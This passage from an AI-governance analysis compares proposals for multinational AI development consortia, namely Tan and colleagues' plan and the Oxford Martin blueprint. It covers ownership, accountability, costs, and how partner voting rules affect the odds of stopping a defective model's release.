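Tan and colleagues leave the legal structure open. They consider a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, and a federation whose members keep much of their autonomy, and they expect the final structure to be custom-made. The choice would largely determine who answers for the model. After a merger, one company would own the weights and could be sued or fined like any integrator. In a federation, the owner of the base model and the owner of a national version could each blame the other for a fault, unless their agreement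 specified who had to test what.

Under the proposal, the company would start with four laboratories instead of twenty and leave commercial decisions to its managers. It would have milestones and a plan for closing down if it missed them. Members would get no permanent national quotas for contributions. This matters for safety as well as efficiency, because a country with a guaranteed share could insist that the company use its data even after the data had failed a review.

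They estimate that ten people could build a first product on existing open models in three months, using 100,000 GPU-hours costing about $150,000. Under the assumptions used for JUPITER, those GPU-hours amount to around 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The project could test whether the laboratories work well together, but it would be far smaller than a frontier training run.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on accountability. Investigators can examine a British wing after a crash, as they examined Boeing's batteries, but a model with merged weights may have no separate British part to examine.

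### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has similar aims but gives governments a larger role. Its 29 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little computing to compete alone, form a partnership that would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states. Data centres elsewhere could help with training.

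Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. Founding states would have more say than research partners that joined later. Appointed managers would run the partnership day to day under the states' oversight. Abecassis and colleagues hope this arrangement will avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects.

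The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. This decision affects safety more than the blueprint acknowledges, because only a central operator can withdraw a faulty model from every user.

Members will have strong views on such decisions because of the cost. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster costing $20.6 billion, though it warns that these figures are unreliable. A government that has paid a tenth of that will not readily accept that a manager or another member can cancel the release.

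### Slow decisions and watchful partners

Tan and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to shared control. A consortium has to act as quickly and coherently as a single laboratory, but its members have different incentives, and dividing ownership and accountability among them makes coordination harder. They cite the fusion project ITER and the satellite system Galileo, where wavering budgets and political disputes caused long delays. Delay could be dangerous once a model is in use, because a committee that takes two months to approve a release may take as long to approve a withdrawal.

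Defenders of shared projects can reply that the partners watch one another, as Harack and colleagues argued about states. Abecassis and colleagues make a related argument, that members with different interests would find it harder to keep a model's benefits from everyone else. That is a good reason to expect less hoarding but a poor one to expect more safety, since the same disagreements could make it harder to hold back a dangerous model.

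How much protection the partners provide depends on what one of them can do with a warning. Suppose five partners test a model independently before release. Each has a 30% chance of finding a serious defect if there is one, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a defective model | Chance of stopping a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one partner can stop the release | 83% | 23% |
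| Three of the five must agree to stop it | 16% | 0.1% |

Under majority rule, the partners are less likely to stop a defective model than any one of them would be alone. If each partner has a veto, they catch most defects but also hold up nearly a quarter of sound releases. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, and which part of the problem matters more depends on the voting rule.

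The 83% figure also assumes that the partners test independently. If all five read the same report from the coordinator, they will all miss whatever the coordinator missed. Each may also make less effort because it expects the others to be thorough. If each partner's chance of finding the defect fell to 15%, the five together would find it 56% of the time, so a single integrator with a 60% chance would do better.

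A consortium could reduce the delay by letting any partner pause a release but not block it permanently. The pause might last two weeks, for example, while the partner showed its evidence to a board named in advance. The board would then have to decide, and record how each member voted and why. The coordinator would still answer to regulators and to anyone the model harmed, but it could use that record to recover part of the cost from members who voted to ignore a warning.
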